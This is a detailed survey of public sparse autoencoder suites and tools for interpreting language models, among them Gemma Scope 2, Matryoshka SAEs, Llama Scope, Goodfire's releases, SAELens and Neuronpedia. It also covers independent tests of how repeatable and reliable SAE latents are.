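Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders read four layers of one model, whereas Anthropic's diffing work used crosscoders to compare two models. Tools that span layers are hard to scale because each latent can write to every later layer, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters. McDougall and colleagues split the parameters across many chips and reduced the computation with a variant of code by Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's SAE paper. They also built each multi-layer tool from SAEs they had already trained, skipping latents that duplicated one from an earlier layer.

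On an example prompt, cross-layer transcoders gave simpler circuit graphs than single-layer ones, as Anthropic had found. Adding a direct connection around the latents made the graphs simpler still. The joint review of circuit tracing had found no such benefit on GPT-2, so the benefit may depend on the model, the prompt or how the graphs are measured.

McDougall and colleagues trained the new SAEs with a second penalty specifically for latents that are active too often, which fixed the problem. A strong version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. For some settings, they also released several SAEs trained from different random starting points, so that outsiders can test which latents recur across them.

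### The Matryoshka loss

The other major change addresses feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" because that name had its own latent.

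Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose "female" adds 1 unit to the activation in one direction and "Lily" adds 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. An accurate description of the word "Lily" uses two latents. But if the Lily latent points along the sum of the two directions, the female latent can stay off, and the SAE gets the same perfect reconstruction with one active latent. Any training method that rewards using fewer active latents will favour the second solution.

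Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in order and require the early ones to work without the later ones:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The first reconstruction, x̂₁, uses only a small first group of latents. The second uses that group and the next, and so on until x̂ₙ uses them all. In the "Lily" example, suppose the female latent is in the first group and the Lily latent is in the second. If the female latent stays off, the first reconstruction misses both units and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1, so training now discourages leaving a gap in the general latent. Once the female latent fires, the Lily latent only has to add what is particular to Lily.

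Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. The table compares the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE that also averaged 40 active latents. They measured absorption by how often latents for a token's first letter failed to fire because a more specific latent had replaced them.

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
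|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to represent one first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. They are worth the extra time, especially as the spliced loss was about the same when more latents were active. They also stayed about the same or improved on almost all measures as they grew, while other designs often got worse. However, the first-letter test is narrow, and was chosen because the right answer is obvious. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run.

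Google DeepMind says in its announcement that Matryoshka training resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious, and list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question. They evaluate reconstruction, how often latents fire and how well a language model can explain them, but not absorption.

The idea came partly from outside the company. Two grant-makers funded the work by Bussmann and colleagues, though Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team was a co-author. The team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had moved away from basic SAE research by the time the suite came out, but it hoped others would find the tools useful.

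### Who has used the suites

The popularity of the Gemma models is weak evidence of how widely the SAEs are used. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, report more than a billion downloads of Gemma models but give no figure for Gemma Scope. The indirect signs of use on Hugging Face, which hosts the files, are modest. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the collection of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, had 14 likes in September 2025, and the site listed eight models that cite Lieberum and colleagues. Likes are a poor measure of research use, though, and the files are too large for casual downloading. The attention SAEs for the 2B model alone, in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att*, take up 175 GB.

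Counting citations can also overstate how often researchers use the released weights. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) credits its JumpReLU design to Lieberum and colleagues, but a researcher can borrow the design without using the weights.

Studies that needed the weights are better evidence. For example, the circuit-tracer library at first relied partly on Gemma Scope's transcoders. Tracing a computation through Gemma 2 2B requires a transcoder for each of its 26 layers, so without the release someone would have had to train all 26 first.

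In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their direction barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. Chopra then ran both sets of activations through nine of the suite's SAEs, covering three layers and three widths. After training on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the similarity between the lists of latent strengths at layer 22 had fallen to 0.557 in the widest SAE. Chopra used ready-made descriptions from Neuronpedia to identify the latents that had changed, and found that some had nothing to do with the task.

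That drop may overstate how much the model's behaviour changed, because a small shift in an activation can push many latents across their thresholds and make the lists look very different. Even so, most individuals could not have done the study if they had first had to train nine SAEs and label their latents.

Other projects have made the suites easier to use. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2, though they were still adding labels for some models. Users could also trace circuits in Gemma 3 on the site. The Google DeepMind team said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would switch its exercises to the new suite. This is evidence of use in research and teaching, but it doesn't show that anyone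 at Google applies SAEs to Gemini.

Google has since released Gemma 4, but in August 2026 its documentation for Gemma Scope still listed the suite for Gemma 3 as the current version. The SAEs for Gemma 4 on Neuronpedia come from Decode Research, which runs the site and released them in May 2026. They use the Matryoshka loss.

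## Llama Scope and other releases from universities, nonprofits and individuals

Google DeepMind's suites help only people who study Gemma. Outsiders trained the SAEs for Llama, Meta's family of open models, and many of those for Qwen, although Alibaba has its own suite. Anyone with a good graphics card can now train an SAE in a few hours. Covering every layer of a model takes much more work, and some small releases are far better tested than others.

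### Llama Scope

In October 2024, three months after the first Gemma Scope, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Each of the model's 32 layers has four types of SAE, each in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents. Three types reconstruct the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output respectively, and the fourth is a transcoder for the MLP.

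The Fudan team started from OpenAI's TopK rule and changed it in three ways. The first change was to how the rule chooses which latents to keep. OpenAI fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1, so a latent's strength measured how much it added to the reconstruction. The Fudan team let the lengths vary and ranked latents by strength multiplied by length. For example, a latent with strength 3 and a direction of length 0.5 adds 1.5, so it ranks below a latent with strength 2 and a direction of length 1, which adds 2.

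The team also began training with many active latents and gradually reduced the number to 50. After training, it replaced the TopK rule with a JumpReLU threshold shared by all the latents in an SAE, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, as in Gemma Scope.

The researchers then tested the SAEs on longer passages than those used in training and on Llama's instruction-tuned version. The SAEs worked fairly well in both cases. The second result agrees with what Lieberum and colleagues found when they applied SAEs trained on the base model to Gemma's chat model, and it saves other researchers from training a separate suite for each version of a model. The researchers also compared the narrow and wide SAEs, and concluded that feature splitting in the wide ones brings out new features.

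| | Llama Scope | First Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with a few layers of 27B and of the 9B chat model |
| SAEs | 256 | More than 400, or over 2,000 with all sparsity levels |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 and 131,072 | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Latents in total | About 21 million | More than 30 million |
| Parameters in total | About 170 billion | Hundreds of billions |
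| Training tokens per SAE | No total given | 4 to 16 billion |
| Computing power | No total given | About 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B |

Llama Scope has nearly as many latents as Gemma Scope, although it covers only one language model. The computing power used to train them is harder to compare, because He and colleagues don't give a total for Llama Scope's 256 SAEs. They do report that a single A100, a common data-centre chip, is enough to train one SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model.

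The OpenMOSS team released its training code with the weights. It has since renamed the package *Llamascopium* (OpenMOSS, 2024) and added support for crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and Huawei's Ascend chips. The team credits SAELens, a widely used open library, for much of the package's design.

In *MMDiff*, other researchers trained SAEs on all 32 layers of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that handles images as well as text, and compared them with Llama Scope's SAEs.

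### What the Fudan group did next

In February 2025, the group released Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for a version of Llama 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning. File names on Neuronpedia indicate that one of these SAEs was trained on 400 million tokens of web text and 400 million of mathematics. The total of 800 million is a tenth to a fifth of what Google DeepMind used for most of its Gemma 2 SAEs.

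In work from August 2025, the group also studied why SAEs trained on attention outputs have so many dead latents. It found that attention outputs mostly lie in a small part of the activation space, so a latent that starts out pointing elsewhere may never fire. The group proposed starting all the latents inside that part.

Its newest suite, Llama Scope 2, covers Qwen3-1.7B despite the name, and Neuronpedia dates it to April 2026. It combines transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa, which breaks attention into many sparse parts. This lets circuit graphs include attention, which Anthropic's original method held fixed.

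The Fudan group has also used its code to study how features arise during training. For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, 2026), it trained crosscoders on copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Most features began to form around a specific point, and more complex ones emerged later. The group started by copying an existing method and now develops it further, though on models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

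### EleutherAI and Goodfire

EleutherAI released SAEs for Llama 3 8B in July 2024, before Llama Scope. They were trained on the residual stream using about 8.5 billion tokens of web text, an amount comparable to Gemma Scope's. EleutherAI released *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* when only the layer 24 SAE had finished training and the rest were early checkpoints. This was fine for studying layer 24, but anyone tracing a concept across layers could have mistaken a difference in training for a difference between layers.

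For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI focused on layers 23 and 29. The SAEs in *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* have 262,144 latents each, twice as many as Llama Scope's widest. EleutherAI trained them with OpenAI's extra loss term, which lets users change the number of active latents after training. It also released SAEs for the small Pythia models in August 2024 and for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in January 2025.

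Goodfire, which wanted SAEs for a product, put a chat interface online in September 2024 that let visitors steer Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on ordinary web text gave interesting latents but did not transfer well to chat, and that training on a million real chatbot conversations worked best. Goodfire suspected that many latents that affect a chat model's behaviour fire on the special tokens that mark its turns, which web text lacks. The later result on template tokens from Minder and colleagues supports this.

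A broader mix of conversations and web text gave more varied latents, but more of them were dead or very rare, and the interpretable ones seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire guessed that latents become interpretable before they become good for steering. If so, interpretability ratings of an SAE's latents would be a poor guide to whether the SAE can be used to control a model.

Goodfire released SAE weights in January 2025 for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives their average number of active latents, 91 and 121, but not how accurately they reconstruct activations. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report removing about 30% of the latents for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model because they were harmful or dead. Removing harmful latents is a sensible precaution for a public product, but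 it makes the SAEs less useful to safety researchers, who may want to study them.

Later in 2025, Goodfire trained two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, using general reasoning problems for one and mathematics for the other. The company reported two oddities in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). Steering worked only after R1 had begun its reasoning with its usual opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Steering some latents too strongly first returned R1 to its normal behaviour and then made its output incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

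Few outsiders can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent. People can use these to study the latents, but testing one on new text still requires running R1. According to the download page, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong version of one SAE and replaced it on 17 April.

By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The released weights remain useful without them, and Neuronpedia added support for the 70B SAE "by popular demand".

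Meta made all the Llama work possible by publishing the models' weights, but it does not seem to have released an official SAE suite like Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.1 8B lists SAEs only from the Fudan group and EleutherAI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the page omits Goodfire's SAE for the same model.

### Training one SAE for several layers

Most of these groups trained a separate SAE for every layer they covered, which takes a lot of compute. One of Llama Scope's wide SAEs has more than a billion parameters. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of SAEs needed by training one for several neighbouring layers. This can work because each layer changes the residual stream only a little, so activations in neighbouring layers point in similar directions.

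Let A be the computing power needed to run the language model and collect its activations, T the power needed to train one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups. The two costs are:

one SAE per layer: A + LT

one SAE per group: A + GT

To choose the groups, the researchers measure the average angle between each pair of layers on 10 million tokens and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. For each possible number of groups, they take the largest distance within each group and average these distances. They choose the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, because reconstruction worsens faster above that value. The last layer always gets its own SAE.

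| Model | Layers | Groups | Computing power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% |

Sharing made the SAEs slightly worse. The share of variance they failed to explain rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and splicing them in raised prediction loss by about 0.6 percentage points more than it did without sharing. Automated ratings of the latents barely changed, although these covered only 64 latents per SAE. Sharing also reduces the number of latents to label, and labelling a large set automatically can cost thousands of dollars.

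A team with a fixed budget could instead train a smaller SAE for every layer. On Pythia-1B, the smaller SAEs raised prediction loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for grouped SAEs that took the same computing power. Dividing the layers into equal groups gave 6.6%, and on Pythia-160M it beat the groups based on angles. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sharing an SAE between layers, and choosing the groups carefully adds little.

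Ghilardi and colleagues did all their training on eight AMD chips supplied by a cloud company, and their longest run took about 24 hours. They did not test models above 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a suite like Llama Scope could save as much.

### SAEs from individuals and small teams

Three 2026 releases on the site Hugging Face, all for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, give an idea of what training SAEs now costs. The small company Kroonen AI released *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026). A user of the site posted *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026). Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) released *REINS-SAE* with a conference paper on using SAEs to make models refuse harmful requests.

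| | Kroonen AI | Layer 18 SAE | REINS-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B and 2B, base |
| Coverage | MLP output, one layer | Residual stream, one layer | Residual stream, all 32 and 24 layers |
| Latents per SAE | 16,384 | 40,960 | 20,480 and 16,384 |
| Training tokens per SAE | About 50 million | 200 million | 350 million |
| Hardware | One RTX 4090 | One RTX PRO 6000 | Not stated |
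| Active latents per token | Not stated | 128 | About 128 |
| Reconstruction error | No comparable figure | About 13% | 11% and 9.5% |

Kroonen AI needed about four hours on one consumer graphics card. At its stated speed of 5,440 tokens per second, collecting the activations took more than two and a half of those hours. The work required little compute largely because it used little data. Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens, 80 times as many, for its SAEs of the same width on Gemma 2 9B. Collecting that many activations on Kroonen AI's card would take about eight and a half days.

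Kroonen AI reports that none of its latents are dead, but this means little without the average number of active latents. If the sparsity penalty is too weak, every latent will fire, and most may fire all the time. The company also trained an SAE on a version of Qwen that it had fine-tuned to have a personality, and found latents unique to that version. But two SAEs can differ by chance even when trained on the same model. Others cannot check the finding because the company did not release the second SAE.

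The layer 18 SAE has much fuller documentation, including negative results. Its author looked for latents that fire around words such as "however", "wait" and "let me", expecting them to reflect reasoning. Strengthening five of these latents lowered the model's score on 50 school mathematics problems by 8 percentage points. The author concluded that the latents represent the rhetoric of reasoning and don't help with the calculation.

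The author then picked latents that were more active in correct answers or in wrong ones, and used them as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 76 of 100 test problems, compared with 74 when the reward depended only on the answer. The author counts this as a pass, but a difference of two problems between single training runs could easily be chance. A longer run raised the score on 500 problems from 64% before training to 83%, but a comparison with the untrained model doesn't show how much the SAE contributed.

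*REINS-SAE* is the most useful of the three for further research. It covers every layer, reports error and dead-latent rates for both models, and warns that these figures do not establish what any latent means. Its training text includes 50 million tokens from two collections of safety-related conversations.

Individuals can now train SAEs for every layer of a model too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the 64 layers of a larger Qwen model, trained on 110 million tokens of programming text per layer. Its author kept the checkpoints from 50 million tokens because they reconstruct the model's written reasoning better than the final versions do. Further training on code apparently made the SAEs worse at this, so a user who downloaded only the final files to study reasoning would get the poorer set.

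## Shared libraries, hosting sites and researchers who changed labs

A released SAE is a file of numbers, so to use it a researcher needs code that runs the language model, copies the activation at the right layer and passes it to the SAE, and a way to find out what the active latents mean. A few free tools do this, and a small, overlapping group of people maintains them. AI companies use the same tools to share SAEs with outsiders, but mostly use their own code to study their commercial models.

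### What each tool does

TransformerLens is a library that lets researchers save any activation as a model runs, or change it and see how the output changes. It now works with more than 9,000 open models. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda was frustrated that there was plenty of free software for running and training models but very little for looking inside them. Its main features are modelled on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. Joseph Bloom later maintained the library, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson do so now.

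SAELens trains SAEs and loads ones that other people have trained. Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin wrote it, and Chanin now develops it at Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller developed dictionary_learning, another training library. It relies on nnsight, an alternative to TransformerLens. Marks and Mueller released the first version with a set of SAEs for Pythia-70M in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They later corrected the post because it had overstated the reconstruction errors.

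EleutherAI has separate tools for training and labelling. Sparsify trains SAEs and transcoders. According to a copy of its documentation on GitHub, it computes activations as it needs them, whereas most other libraries, including SAELens, save them to disk. Google DeepMind also saved activations to disk for Gemma Scope.

EleutherAI's labelling tool, delphi, uses a language model to describe each latent, then tests the description with a judge model. In the detection test, the judge uses the description to pick out the passages on which the latent fires. In the fuzzing test, the judge is given passages with some words highlighted and classifies whether the highlights match the description. Hugging Face's *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an SAE from July 2026, scored 0.725 on detection and 0.799 on fuzzing, where 1 is perfect.

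Neuronpedia gives each latent a web page with a label, the passages that activate it most strongly and the next tokens it makes more likely. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. The site was once a game in which players explained neurons. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question, and rebuilt the site around SAEs.

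### From a downloaded file to a steered model

SAELens' *Usage Guide* has short scripts for most of the steps needed to find, for example, which latents are active in Gemma 2 2B after the words "The capital of France is".

The researcher first loads the language model, then requests an SAE by its release name and its position in the release, such as layer 12 with 16,384 latents, and SAELens downloads the weights. The older TransformerLens interface can easily cause an unnoticed error at this stage. By default, it rearranges the model's weights, which changes the activations but not the predictions. Most SAEs were trained on the original activations, so the researcher has to turn this processing off.

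Next, the researcher runs the model on the sentence. At layer 12, the model represents each token as a list of 2,304 numbers. The encoder turns the list for the last token, "is", into 16,384 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the script prints the ten largest with their index numbers.

A latent's index number doesn't show what the latent represents, so researchers look it up on Neuronpedia, where most labels are guesses by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled one Gemma Scope 2 latent "the concept of drift" and another "for and let loops with j". The second label had no score on its Neuronpedia page, which means nobody had tested it there. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explain that scoring a label costs even more than writing one, and that labels depend on subjective choices such as the prompt's wording and the data shown to the labelling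 model.

Labels also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels with ones from a newer method (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, 2025). Two studies could therefore give the same latent different names, so a paper should report the latent's number as well as its label. Researchers should also read the passages and try new ones, including sentences that should not activate the latent.

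To steer with the latent, the researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the third latent had the direction (0.6, 0.8), so steering with α = 5 moves x from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The later layers then use the new x. Neuronpedia lets visitors steer many models in a browser. Strong steering can make a model worse at everything else, and EleutherAI has a tool that helps to check for this. The tool takes a spreadsheet of latents and steering strengths, finds the SAEs by their SAELens names, and runs standard tests on the steered model. *Easily evaluate SAE steered models with EleutherAI* tests a model steered strongly toward dogs on abstract mathematics.

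The researcher could also switch latents off. SAELens can add the SAE's reconstruction error back when they do this, as Anthropic did when it clamped latents in Claude. One script in the guide switches off the ten strongest latents without adding the error back, so the output would change partly because those latents are off and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. To separate the two effects, the researcher could compare the output with what the model produces using the SAE's full reconstruction, instead of with the untouched model's output.

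### Why common formats matter

A shared format saves users from writing code for each lab's files and working out which layer an SAE reads and how to scale its input. Switching from Google's SAEs to Alibaba's then mostly means changing a few names. On its download page for Gemma Scope 2, Google tells users to install SAELens and gives a few lines of code for loading an SAE. McDougall and colleagues also recommend using an SAE with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active, for most tasks.

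Alibaba's SAEs are in the same catalogue. SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* lists 128 of them, two for each of the model's 64 layers. For each SAE, it gives the layer's name in both TransformerLens and Hugging Face's own library, which use different names for the same layer.

SAEs in an unsupported format are harder to use. Goodfire released its Llama SAEs in January 2025, but SAELens (2025) could not load them until 27 October. Neuronpedia added the 70B SAE in November.

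By November 2026, Neuronpedia hosted both Google's and Alibaba's suites. It covered Google's much more fully, with demonstrations and circuit tracing as well as pages for latents throughout the models. For Alibaba's, Lin and Chanin listed only one middle layer for each of three Qwen models in May 2026. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page could read about latents, but had to download the weights to search for them by running their own text through the model.

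Documentation for shared SAEs and libraries also needs maintenance. Google's page and SAELens' guide use different release names for the residual-stream SAEs of the same Gemma 3 model, so copying one of them may cause an error. Google's page also describes SAEs for the 4B chat model as trained on the 270M base model, which looks like text left over from another page. TransformerLens has deprecated its older interface, but SAELens' guide still recommends tools built on that interface for Gemma 2.

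A bug in a shared library can affect many studies at once. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announced interp-engine, a tool that Neuronpedia built to run its own site and then released. It uses the same 34 names for places in a model, whatever the model's design. Lin's team compared its output with that of other tools on more than 50 models, found several errors in the other tools, and helped fix them.

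### Use, funding and maintenance

In March 2025, Neuronpedia covered 11 models and had more than 60 million latents and other items, with over 4 terabytes of data. In November 2026, it listed more than 40 models and over 5 terabytes. These figures don't measure how many people use the site.

Both projects keep their code on GitHub, and the figures from there are only slightly better. Ecosyste.ms' *neuronpedia* listed 794 stars, which are a kind of bookmark, and 98 copies of the code on 14 April 2026. SourcePulse's *SAELens* lists 1,220 stars, without a date. This is a respectable following for specialist software, but a star doesn't show that anyone ran the code.

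Neuronpedia's money comes largely from grants. The Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for its first year as an SAE site, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. The site's supporters now include Open Philanthropy, Manifund and Anthropic. Decode Research, a small organisation outside Google, also applied for a grant to cover the computing costs of making and labelling 40 million latent pages for Google's Gemma Scope. In a comment on Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that he had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it.

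The site also depends heavily on one person. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the site's primary contributor, mentions no plans to make money and does not guarantee that the content is correct. Lin reduced this dependence by publishing the code and data in March 2025. If the site closed, others could restore the pages and labels, but someone would have to pay for the chips that run the models.

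Neuronpedia's recent projects are mostly about other methods. Its main announcements since May 2026 cover attention heads, a new tool called the Jacobian lens, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. In November it added 8.6 million ordinary neurons, the units SAEs were meant to improve on. It still adds SAEs for new models but no longer depends on interest in SAEs.

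### Whether labs use the public tools

The labs use public tools mainly on open models and for publishing their work. The sample script in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* uses TransformerLens to collect activations from GPT-2 small. OpenAI also worked with Neuronpedia on a viewer for a small model that writes Python. Researchers at Meta trained transcoders for use with circuit-tracer. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) credit Zheng Zhao with helping to add support for these transcoders.

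For larger internal work, the labs have written their own code. Anthropic had its own tool, Garcon, before TransformerLens existed, and it has kept the engineering behind its Claude SAEs private. Google DeepMind built a tool called Mishax and released it with the first Gemma Scope suite. Lieberum and colleagues say Mishax made much of the work behind Gemma Scope possible.

One reason companies keep their code separate is the size of their models. Commercial models run on many chips at once, using software tuned for speed, and a library designed for small experiments would be a poor fit. Goodfire ran into this problem even with an open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire added code for collecting activations to a fast inference server, the software that runs a model for its users. The company could then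 apply its main methods to the model in a single overnight run. Secrecy is another reason, although a lab could run public code without anyone outside knowing.

### Researchers who changed labs

Author lists and stated affiliations show that several people who worked on SAEs or related tools have moved.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Lead author of the 2023 paper on Pythia | Co-author of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 |
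| Jeff Wu | Co-author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper | Named on later Anthropic papers |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Co-author of a critical test of SAEs | Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, 2026 |
| Callum McDougall | Tutorials for TransformerLens, and co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic's interpretability team | TransformerLens, then Google DeepMind |

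These moves can't explain why Anthropic took up SAEs. The company was already training them when Bricken and colleagues published their paper in October 2023, and the paper's author list doesn't include Cunningham, Jeff Wu or Kantamneni. (The Yifan Wu on the list is a different person.) Cunningham and Jeff Wu had also published their methods, so Anthropic could have used those without hiring either of them.

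A new colleague can still bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings fail or what a bad training run looks like early on. The best candidate for this kind of transfer is McDougall, who worked on SAEs for Claude and later led the paper on Google's largest release. But the Google team had already released a large suite, and author lists don't show what McDougall brought. They also omit anyone who joined a lab and published nothing.

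Hiring an SAE researcher doesn't mean that a lab uses SAEs. Kantamneni's work at Anthropic is on a different method, which explains activations in sentences instead of latents. Experience with SAEs and their weaknesses may be as useful for developing a replacement as for working on SAEs.

Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how four teams from different organisations divided the work of building and testing eleven transcoder designs for the 2025 review of circuit tracing. Anthropic's researchers had also spent considerable time helping other groups to implement the method correctly. An account of such work is better evidence that know-how crossed between organisations than a change of affiliation, because it records what people shared.

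## Independent tests of what SAEs find and whether they help

Public weights and libraries made SAEs easier to use and criticise. From 2024, studies tested whether SAE latents are reliable and whether they beat simpler methods at practical tasks. SAEs did worse than many researchers had hoped, although some studies are less damaging than their titles suggest.

Outside researchers could not run these tests on the SAEs for Claude or GPT-4 because Anthropic and OpenAI kept them private. Several of the studies used SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and shared training code let other groups train their own. Many of the critics also build SAEs, which makes their negative results more credible.

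### Repeatability

If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, the random weights they start training from shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that determines those weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if it closely matched its partner. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

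The same problem appeared in three language models and with several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strength learned more consistent features from run to run than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, although TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better.

Anthropic had compared two one-layer transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 between matched latents. That result looked more encouraging, but the test was easier to pass because several latents could share the same match.

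A latent that appears in only one SAE may still be meaningful, because two SAEs can divide the same material differently, as when one has a single latent for base64 and another has three. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the model's features. Failing to find a latent for deception in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

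### Latents that fail to fire

A latent can also look reliable and still miss obvious cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered feature absorption, which Matryoshka training tries to fix, and described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They chose the task of identifying a token's first letter, which has an indisputable answer. They trained a probe for each letter, found the SAE latents that best matched it, and looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the latents missed.

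In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction included the first-letter information. Someone reading only the texts on which the S latent fired would have no reason to suspect a gap. This failure, called absorption, occurred in SAEs for several language models, and changing the SAE's width or sparsity did not remove it.

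Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. A latent for dangerous requests might fire on most of them but miss a type that has its own latent, and a high score on typical examples would hide the gap. Matryoshka SAEs have a much lower absorption rate on the spelling task, which shows that better training can reduce the problem. It is unclear how often absorption affects concepts that can't be checked against a simple spelling rule.

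### Measures that disagree

Researchers had mostly compared SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) created SAEBench to test whether SAEs that do well on that plot are also better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of eight designs on small open models and scored them on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
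| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well with the reconstruction spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description where a latent fires |
| Feature absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss tokens they should cover |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent or a few can identify a labelled concept |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but spares other knowledge |
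| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for gender, for example, stops a biased classifier from relying on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents for one concept affects only that concept's classifier |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone |

The clearest disagreement between measures was over Matryoshka SAEs, which did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but much better on measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts. This advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Choosing by reconstruction alone would therefore have ruled out the design that was better for many purposes.

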